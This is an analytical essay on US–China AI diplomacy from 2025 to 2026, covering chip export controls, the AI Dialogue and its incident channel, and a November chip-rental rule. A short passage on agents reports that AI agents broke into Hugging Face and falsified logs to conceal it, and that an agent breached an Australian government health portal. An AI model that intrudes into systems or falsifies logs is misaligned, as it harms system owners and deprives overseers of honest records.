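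Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion", because Beijing would keep building its own industry regardless of what it was allowed to buy. So far he looks right. Within days of the H200 announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the chips to protect Huawei and that its government had "figured out" the American strategy. Lutnick had explained much the same strategy on television five months earlier.

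Supporters of controls usually defend them as a way to stay ahead. Moolenaar argued in December 2025 that total computing power would decide the race and that Huawei was about to fall back, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He thought selling the H200 would waste an advantage the controls had created. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports.

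Amodei has also argued that controls can bring China to an agreement. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that democracies deny their rivals advanced chips while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that joined them. As the coalition grew, even its worst adversaries would eventually do better by accepting its terms than by competing. On this view, selling chips early is a mistake because Washington gives up something it could later trade for a commitment.

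The chip controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. Biden's officials were unwilling to do so when the Chinese raised the issue in Geneva. Moolenaar wants to keep the controls because they are slowing China down, so he would have little reason to trade them for meetings. The Trump administration was willing to trade, but it asked for magnets and money rather than talks on AI safety.

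Both sides also assume that Beijing wants American chips enough to change its behaviour to get them, and they disagree about whether to supply the chips before or after it changes. Beijing's conduct since July 2025 casts doubt on that assumption, but less than it first seems to, because Beijing let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese companies kept renting American computing power abroad. Beijing apparently wants the computing power but would rather have too little for a few years than rely on Washington for it.

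### What came before the AI Dialogue

The order of events favours neither argument very strongly.

| American decision | Relations at the time | Government AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip controls | Both presidents wanted to repair relations after the balloon affair | Agreed the following month |
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed | Tariff pause since May, with trade talks continuing | None agreed before the autumn escalation |
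| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | Trade truce since October | Agreed in September 2026 |

China agreed to AI talks in 2023 just after losing access to chips, but did not do so after regaining access to some in July 2025. It responded to the H20 sales by summoning Nvidia. The H200 sale came before the AI Dialogue, but the two were nine months apart, and Beijing kept the chips out for most of that time. It therefore seems unlikely that China agreed to the dialogue in exchange for the chips.

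The leverage argument is slightly stronger. The chip controls were in force both times China agreed to talks, and they gave its delegation something to ask for in Geneva. But they had been in force since October 2022, including the two years without any formal talks, so they can't explain why Beijing agreed again in September 2026. Other American restrictions did contribute to the Busan truce, since Washington could offer to suspend its ownership rule. But that rule had provoked the Chinese controls that Washington then wanted lifted.

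The truce is the more convincing explanation. Each government had just learned how much damage the other could do, which gave both a reason to keep the relationship calm for a year. Trump and Xi also agreed at Busan to visit each other in 2026. They met in Beijing in May and again in September, when they agreed on the AI Dialogue, and the visits gave officials a deadline for an announcement. The truce also helped to contain arguments about chips. When BIS issued its May reminder about Chinese companies' offices abroad, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Lawyers told Liu that the guidance was closer to a clarification than a new restriction. Beijing did no more than protest, and the September agreement went ahead.

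A truce alone is not enough to produce AI talks, since a tariff pause was already in force when Washington allowed H20 sales to China and the two governments arranged none. Something else must have made AI worth discussing by September 2026, most likely the models that both countries released that year.

These sales were a poor test of whether chip exports could lead to safety dialogue, because there is no sign that Washington asked for dialogue in return. The chips may also not have been what Beijing most wanted. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs to make its own AI processors. The H200's memory is already attached, so H200 sales don't give Huawei memory for those processors. A serious attempt to trade chips for safety talks would probably have to include high-bandwidth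 memory or chipmaking equipment, the exports American officials would be most reluctant to allow.

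## Frontier model releases and the dialogue agreed in September 2026

On the public record, neither Washington nor Beijing cut off contact over a new AI model in 2025 or 2026. Official contact on AI grew from none in early 2025 to a presidential agreement to talk in May 2026 and a fuller agreement in September. But both agreements came out of summits, where presidents need something to announce, so it is hard to tell how much the new models influenced them.

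### DeepSeek and the charge of copying

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 as a free download. The model roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many maths and programming tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American chip export rule. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day.

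Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he welcomed the idea that companies could build AI more cheaply. Other officials soon attributed part of DeepSeek's success to copying. Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which gives it some of the other's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to build a competitor.

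Moolenaar and the senior Democrat on his House committee urged the White House to consider restricting the H20, and the administration restricted it that April. The tariff war had started by then, so DeepSeek was at most one of the reasons. Beijing treated R1 as a national success. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier on the day R1 was released and another with Xi four weeks later.

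The Geneva channel had already lapsed, so Beijing and Washington had no AI talks under way, and neither proposed new ones. A strong Chinese model made Washington want to compete harder, and more than a year passed before the two presidents agreed to discuss AI.

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, and American accusations grew that spring. The White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to an AFP report in TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Beijing blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. Trump and Xi still met in Beijing in May and agreed to start talks on AI.

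American officials and companies were still making the accusation in September, days before Xi's visit to Washington. Beijing denied it and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's summary of Bloomberg's reporting (*川習會倒數4天！美中同意建立AI對話機制 美財長曝談判「非常成功」*). Beijing was prepared to tolerate the accusation but wanted to deter Washington from following it with penalties, an approach that resembles its handling of chip controls.

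### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, because hackers could have exploited its ability to find software flaws. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the danger.

DeepSeek had made American officials worry about losing their lead. With Mythos, an American company was ahead, and the officials worried about what criminals could do with a similar model. Beijing could share that worry, since Chinese banks and power companies also run software with undiscovered flaws. But Mythos could also have divided the two governments. Anthropic does not sell its models to Chinese-owned companies, so Beijing could reasonably have seen Mythos as a tool that only Americans and their partners could use to break into computers.

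Before the May summit, Beijing would not confirm reports that the presidents planned to start AI talks. According to Fudan University's centre for AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for Trump's visit. The centre took even this reply as a sign that AI was an important item on the agenda.

On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, and that one of its main aims would be to keep non-state actors from getting advanced models, TAG24 reports. He did not name Mythos then, but his concern closely matches the reason Anthropic had given for withholding the model five weeks earlier, and he had dealt with Mythos at the Treasury. This is good evidence, though not proof, that Mythos influenced what he wanted from Beijing.

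China confirmed the dialogue five days later, with a different emphasis. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the two leading AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology. He did not mention hackers or non-state actors. The South China Morning Post (2026) linked the talks to both countries' concern that people would misuse powerful systems, but that was the newspaper's explanation, not Guo's.

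Brookings called the agreement a significant outcome of the summit that had received little attention. The trade deals made it easy to overlook. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington emphasised practical wins while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the relationship. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

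The May agreement left most of the work for later, and AFP found few details of what the two sides would discuss. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, expected broader subjects than in 2024, including the effect of AI on jobs for young people. He also suggested discussing American chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. The two sides apparently took a similar approach in September.

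### Agents in other people's systems

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by, for instance, running programs and using websites, caused security incidents over the summer. Agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July and, according to a Reuters account cited by VOA, falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

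The Australian breach matters more for diplomacy because it involved an American company's agent in another government's computers. Australia is an American ally and could ask Washington what had happened. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the breach was an accident or an attack by American intelligence, with little reason to believe an American denial. A channel for reporting incidents is meant for such situations.

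By September Bessent was saying that future discussions could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In May he had stressed keeping models away from non-state actors. He added uncontrollable agents after a summer in which agents had escaped control, which suggests that those incidents changed the American agenda.

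There is much less evidence of this on the Chinese side. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control. He may have had the agents in mind, but China had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, long before the incidents. Four days after Xi spoke, when reporters asked Guo about the new dialogue, he talked about the United Nations and fair global rules.

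GPT-6 Astra is a harder test of whether a release can drive the governments apart. OpenAI began giving selected customers access to it on 3 September, less than three weeks before the talks. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capabilities on its own risk scale. By the definition of a rival deployment, Beijing had more cause to object to Astra than to most commercial models.

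The talks nevertheless took place on schedule, and the Chinese statements about them do not mention Astra. Beijing may have regarded the release as ordinary business, or it may not have wanted to spoil a state visit by Xi. A protest would also have drawn attention to an American lead. Chinese officials may still have complained in private. There is no good evidence that the release helped to produce the talks.

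### An AI exchange inside the trade talks

Reuters first reported on 21 July that the two governments planned AI talks for September, according to Asia Times. The risks of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and intellectual property protection were expected to lead the agenda.

Washington was probably keener on the talks than Beijing. Bessent announced them first, in May, and made the main proposal in September. Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it was afraid of losing the AI race, and they pointed to the partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The dates do not support this explanation, because Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks two months before the conference.

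Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on Sunday 20 September and discussed AI, tariffs and critical minerals for several hours, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. According to UDN, he wanted both countries to agree on their "common threats" and said it was very important for the two largest AI powers to be more open with each other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the same day that the most important subject was how to avoid shared risks.

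According to Greer, the discussion of AI did not touch on American export controls, whereas in Geneva the Chinese delegation had spent much of the meeting on them. Beijing still cared about chips, but the AI exchange in New York was part of a trade negotiation, so Chinese officials could raise their complaints about trade restrictions in other sessions. In Geneva the AI meeting had been their only chance that day. The evidence that export controls did not come up in New York is one American official's account of one day of talks, which Beijing did not publicly confirm.

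Beijing initially gave the exchange little prominence. Xinhua's report on the Sunday trade meeting, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI only in its last sentence. Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesman described the AI part of the meeting as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

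The ministry also disregarded the 2024 Geneva talks when it called this dialogue the first. World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* notes that the 2024 channel came from a meeting between the two countries' foreign ministers. He Lifeng is far more senior than the department head who went to Geneva, and he can settle disputes that a diplomat would have to refer to superiors. But the officials who led the New York talks were specialists in trade and finance. Nothing published about the session shows that people who test AI systems or respond to incidents took part, so it would not pass the second step on the survival scale.

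### Two governments, nearly one text

Shortly before midnight on Friday 25 September, Washington time, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit announced the agreement. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes the passage on AI, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the same wording. On Saturday 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry published eight points of consensus, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the official English version of those on AI. On Monday 28 September, a Commerce Ministry official explained the results of the trade talks in more detail, and Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* carries the full statement.

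| | White House, 25 September | Foreign ministry via Xinhua, 26 September | Chinese Commerce Ministry, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Scope | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
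| Leaders | Not given | Not given | Bessent and He Lifeng, under the trade consultation mechanism |
| First meeting | Implied by "next exchange" | Implied by "next round" | Already held |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November | Before the end of November |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI-related incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

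Apart from the name, the two governments' lines on scope and the incident channel match almost word for word, so officials had probably negotiated them. This is clear progress since Geneva, where the governments described the subject of the meeting differently. Neither government complained about the other in its lines on AI. The White House left out the alleged copying of American models, although intellectual property had been expected near the top of the agenda, and Beijing left out chips.

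The disagreement over what to call AI is mostly harmless, but the White House overstated what Beijing had accepted. It said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and continued to write "artificial intelligence". On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" in American usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

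The dates also differ slightly. The American phrase "by November" could mean before the month begins, whereas both Chinese versions allow a meeting during the month. The Korea Times took the American phrase to refer to the meeting Trump and Xi were expected to hold in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On the most generous reading, the governments had until 30 November to hold another round or set a new date, after which the talks would count as stalled.

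Only the Commerce Ministry put the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. AI came seventh in its list of ten results, between financial services and the extension of the trade truce. The White House put the dialogue among security matters such as Iran's nuclear programme and arms control. Both descriptions are fair, since the trade negotiators had produced the agreement and Washington wanted warnings about security incidents.

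The trade mechanism gives the AI Dialogue two senior leaders who meet often for other reasons, which the Geneva talks never had. It also ties the dialogue to the trade truce. If the truce collapsed, the AI Dialogue would lose its host and probably its meetings. In September the two governments extended the truce by only two months, from 10 November to 10 January 2027. UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制* cites an earlier Financial Times report that Washington offered six months while Beijing wanted the truce to last until the end of Trump's term. If that is right, Beijing had more reason than Washington to avoid any quarrel that might end the truce, including one over AI.

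No version defined "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear how serious one would have to be or what each government would tell the other.

### What neither side would give up

Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He apparently meant that he would not agree to slow the technology down, which ruled out limits on what companies could build or release.

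After the summit, Kratsios wrote that the administration supported dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as rejecting "a globalist scheme of control".

China wants global AI rules made through the United Nations. On 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the new arrangement reflected the American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings, more than China's broader one. In his answer, reported in *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通* by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, Guo did not dispute the suggestion. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and said that China was also willing to keep in touch with Washington through the dialogue.

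Beijing thus gave up little by accepting a narrow American design. The agreement does not stop China from building partnerships with developing countries or promoting its own rules at the UN, and it confirms China's standing as the only country Washington treats as an equal on AI. The mention of "benefits" may also have been a concession to Beijing, since Bessent's public remarks were mostly about threats.

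McGuire, the former National Security Council official, explained at the Council on Foreign Relations why he thought these results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China will therefore resist any limit that would keep it in second place, while the United States will resist limits that would let China catch up. With each new model, both governments see again what they would give up by accepting limits. McGuire still thought talks could help them understand the dangers and build some confidence.

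These limits make the talks easier to sustain. Unlike the missile talks of 1983, the AI Dialogue does not require anyone to hold back an upcoming release, so no release can break its terms. Continuing the contacts after Mythos and Astra was therefore less impressive than it first appears.

### Whether alarm or the summits produced the agreement

The agreement may have come about because Trump and Xi were going to meet anyway and needed results, and agreeing to talk about AI required little of either country. This explanation is simpler than the view that fear of new models and runaway agents brought the two rivals together.

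The timing favours the simpler explanation, that the summits prompted the agreements. Bessent announced the first agreement during one summit, and the governments announced the second at the end of the next. Neither the arrival of Mythos in April nor the attack on Hugging Face in July led to an emergency meeting. The White House listed the AI Dialogue alongside at least 10 million tonnes of coal a year and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

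Badly frightened governments would probably also have done more. Four months passed between the agreement to talk and the first session, and the officials then left the most urgent part, the incident channel, undefined. Trump wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, which does not suggest alarm.

But the need for results does not explain why AI became one of them. Trump and Xi also needed results at Busan in October 2025, after a much more dangerous dispute, yet in the Chinese account of that meeting AI was only one of several promising areas for cooperation. By May 2026 it was the subject of a separate agreement. The presidents and the truce were the same, but the models had become much more capable.

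Two features of the September agreement also suggest that American alarm was real. Bessent's stated concerns changed with events, as he emphasized non-state actors after Mythos and uncontrollable agents after the summer's incidents. Washington also proposed a specific remedy, incident notification, when a promise of more talks would have been enough for a summit announcement.

There is little evidence that Beijing shared the alarm. Chinese officials spoke in public about benefits, governance and the United Nations, though they may have said more in private. Xi reportedly wanted an emergency channel for AI as early as 2023. If that report is right, the models and incidents of 2026 cannot have caused his interest.

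American alarm and the timing of the summits together best explain the dialogue. Worry in Washington, mostly about cyberattacks and AI agents, put AI on the agenda and explains the incident channel. The summits gave officials a deadline and gave Beijing a reason to accept an American proposal that required very little of it. Without them, worried American officials might have gone another year without a meeting, since Biden's officials had pressed for a second round in 2024 and failed to get one.

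If this is right, the AI Dialogue will be most at risk when no summit is approaching. Both presidents planned to attend the APEC meeting in Shenzhen in November and the G20 summit in the United States in December, so officials would have deadlines until the end of 2026. Keeping the dialogue going would be harder in 2027, when they would have to arrange meetings without those deadlines.

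## The November 2026 chip-rental rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington moved to cut off a source of computing power that Chinese companies were already using. This is the most direct test so far of whether talks on AI continue after a hostile move over chips. Beijing threatened countermeasures but did not impose them, and the two presidents discussed AI. But there is no sign that their officials held the separate round of AI talks they had promised for November.

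### The Nvidia scandal

Jensen Huang, one of the strongest American supporters of selling chips to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule. According to VOA, The New York Times reported that he had admitted to an affair with a businesswoman whom US authorities believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China rejects the report. Trump made light of the allegation, saying that officials considered "any pretty woman that comes from China" a spy.

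The affair affected export policy because of the woman's connection to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that she helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury and several other departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, Trump was talking about Megaspeed when he said that Lutnick may have held back to avoid an escalation with China.

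The scandal probably explains only the timing of the new rule, although Rush Doshi, the former Biden official, said that it drove the rule. The rule is 132 pages long, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described a very similar plan in August, citing The Information. One reason given then was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had alleged in July that Moonshot trained it with distilled American models on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

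American officials were therefore already considering this restriction when the two governments agreed on the AI Dialogue in September. The August report also suggests that a model release can strain the talks indirectly. Washington stayed in contact with Beijing after Kimi K3 was released, but the model gave it a reason to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies use.

### What the rule requires

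Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. Smuggled chips would supply another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Both estimates are rough because rental contracts are usually private and smuggling goes unreported.

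Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company headquartered in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion:

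- Computing power at linked data centres counts together. If a Malaysian operator rents a Chinese company 500 H200s at each of two linked sites, the total is about 15.8 million TPP, so its supplier needs a licence.
- A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese.
- A customer from another country also counts if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
- The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

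These conditions still seem to leave a gap, because a Chinese company could apparently rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

A second provision requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need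 licences, except in deals involving only certain approved organisations.

The rental control exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. Large Chinese shopping and video companies could benefit, but the exemption excludes any system that generates new text, images or software. The exemption may also be temporary. Katten points out that the rule's introduction contradicts it by requiring operators serving recommender systems to have a licence after 90 days.

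Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, so the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. BIS is accepting comments until 18 January, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

BIS will review rental applications case by case, whereas it presumes that it will deny most direct sales to China. Rentals can therefore continue where Washington allows them. This makes the rule more useful for bargaining than a ban, since officials can approve or delay licences without rewriting the rule.

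The legal basis is uncertain. BIS now says that a data centre has needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company uses more than half of its computing power, and it encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many of them had some reason to read the older rule differently, because BIS had advised that its controls did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such rentals. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

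### Why reports mention both 750 chips and 330

News reports gave two very different chip counts for the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s, while VOA gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both are right because the threshold is an amount of computing power, and newer chips each supply more of it.

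The H100 and H200 have the same processing speed, which gives each a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Rounding the TPP to 16,000 gives exactly 750. VOA does not name its chip, but dividing 12,000,000 by 330 gives a TPP of about 36,400. This fits the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which does about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers without sparsity:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000

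12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

DeepSeek said it trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 matches the H100's speed, so that cluster had a TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips from one data centre for experiments or a modest service, but it needs US government permission to rent as much computing power as DeepSeek used for a model that is now two years old.

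### The Treasury's part in both

BIS announced that its own rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called this unprecedented and said it might show that coordination between agencies had broken down.

Beijing had a particular reason to notice the Treasury's role, because Bessent leads the American side of the AI Dialogue and his department drafted that year's toughest restriction on Chinese AI companies. In Geneva, too, the Chinese delegation had faced an official whose office had helped draft chip controls. Putting one person in charge of both may have some advantages, because Bessent can judge how a restriction might harm the talks. But he will find it hard to persuade Beijing that the safety talks have nothing to do with holding China back.

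### Threats on Tuesday, a hug on Wednesday

On 17 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's cooperation with other countries. He said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary measures". The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the rule.

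Beijing reacted more strongly than it had to the BIS guidance in May, as one would expect when a government loses something it already has. The ministries also tied the rule to the trade truce by saying it violated the leaders' understandings. Neither ministry threatened to leave the AI Dialogue.

On the evening of Wednesday 18 November, Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport and hugged him. The Straits Times reported that it was the first time Xi had welcomed a foreign leader at an airport since taking power in 2012, and that it returned a courtesy Trump had shown him in September. They held their formal meeting the next day. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new curbs, sat with Trump.

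Xi told Trump that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not immediately resolve. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, took this as a veiled reference to the chip restrictions. According to the Chinese account, the two sides promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Miller points out in *The chip war’s next battleground* that they did not extend the truce beyond 10 January.

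### What the presidents said about AI

The two sides described the discussion of AI differently, and Trump and Bessent also differed from each other.

| | Chinese account | Bessent | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in general | Military AI | AI safety in general |
| Content | The two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control | Humans should take part in military decisions, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" |
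| Status | Xi's proposal to Trump | Agreement between the presidents | Shared wish, with work to follow |
| Form | Official written account | Television interview on 20 November | Remarks to reporters after the summit |

The accounts do not contradict each other, because a promise to keep AI under human control could include military AI, and an action plan could lead to regulations. But China did not publicly confirm the military promise, which was the most specific of the three. The United States had not published its own account of the talks by 20 November.

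Bessent's description of that promise was also inconsistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would stop a drone from choosing even a minor target by itself. He then limited the promise to "major military actions", and later in the interview to launching a "major military operation". A country could keep the last version of the promise while letting thousands of autonomous drones select their own targets, as long as a general had ordered the attack.

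Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing in nearly the same words. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons but is much weaker evidence of what Beijing has accepted. Washington has not made the understanding law, so Trump or his successor could change the policy without asking Congress or Beijing. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military's use of AI, but Frudd reports that Congress has not passed them.

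In the CNBC interview, Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from them. That is wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used OpenAI models. The claim matters because an incident channel would require each government to admit when its own companies' systems had caused harm.

Trump said he wanted reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He sounded more open to joint rules than in September, when he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was. But he did not describe a particular rule, and the Chinese account did not mention regulations.

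Presidential talks on nuclear weapons produced firmer wording that day. Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The three leaders could adopt that sentence without negotiating anything new because it dates from the Cold War, but governments have no such familiar sentence for military AI.

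### No record of a separate AI round

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November, and VOA expected it around or during the Shenzhen summit (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). However, no known public report describes a separate meeting of the AI Dialogue.

The two governments publicised related contacts. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, and Beijing described the presidents' exchange on AI. If technical officials had also met about AI, both governments would have had good reason to say so, especially during a quarrel over chips. Neither mentioned such a meeting, but the officials may still have met quietly, as American and Chinese officials did about nuclear weapons that year.

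Bessent had spoken about the dialogue in the second week of November, at a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that Washington had begun the work by "establishing a new dialogue". He said he still expected the exchange of testing methods, which suggests that the officials had not yet begun it.

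The AI Dialogue therefore met its first deadline only if the presidents' conversation counts as the next exchange, which the wording of the September agreement allows. If it does not count, this is a stall, because the promised date passed without a meeting or a publicly announced new date. Either way, there is no evidence of the expert meeting needed for the second step of the survival scale.

The chip rule may not have caused this. The presidents went ahead with a much more visible meeting after the rule, and officials may have had nothing ready. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, told The Straits Times that the real measure of success was whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements.

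### Huang's return and the minerals pause

Trump lobbied Nvidia to take Huang back, and the company had restored him as chief executive by 24 November. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, called this "a huge victory" for China, saying it showed that Trump believed in exporting technology to China whatever others in Washington wanted.

The pause in Beijing's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire on 27 November. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting it expire, which would have restored the ban without the need to announce a new restriction. Instead, the Commerce Ministry extended the pause on 24 November to 10 January 2027.

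Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it would buy 50 Boeing 737-8 jets. The order was Boeing's biggest from a Chinese airline since 2017 and helped fulfil a promise from the May summit. Hindustan Times, which carries Bloomberg's report, found no evidence that the announcements and Huang's return were connected. Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang came back but might have announced it early as a message to Trump.

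Beijing also conceded very little time, extending the pause by just over six weeks so that it would expire on the same day as the tariff relief and the pause on further rare-earth controls. Washington now had to consider all three when negotiating over the truce.

### Why Beijing held back

Beijing may have restrained itself because it trusted Trump more than his agencies. The public arguments between Bessent and Lutnick supported that view, as did Trump's remark to reporters that there were "two different views" on how to handle Megaspeed, both acceptable. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option".

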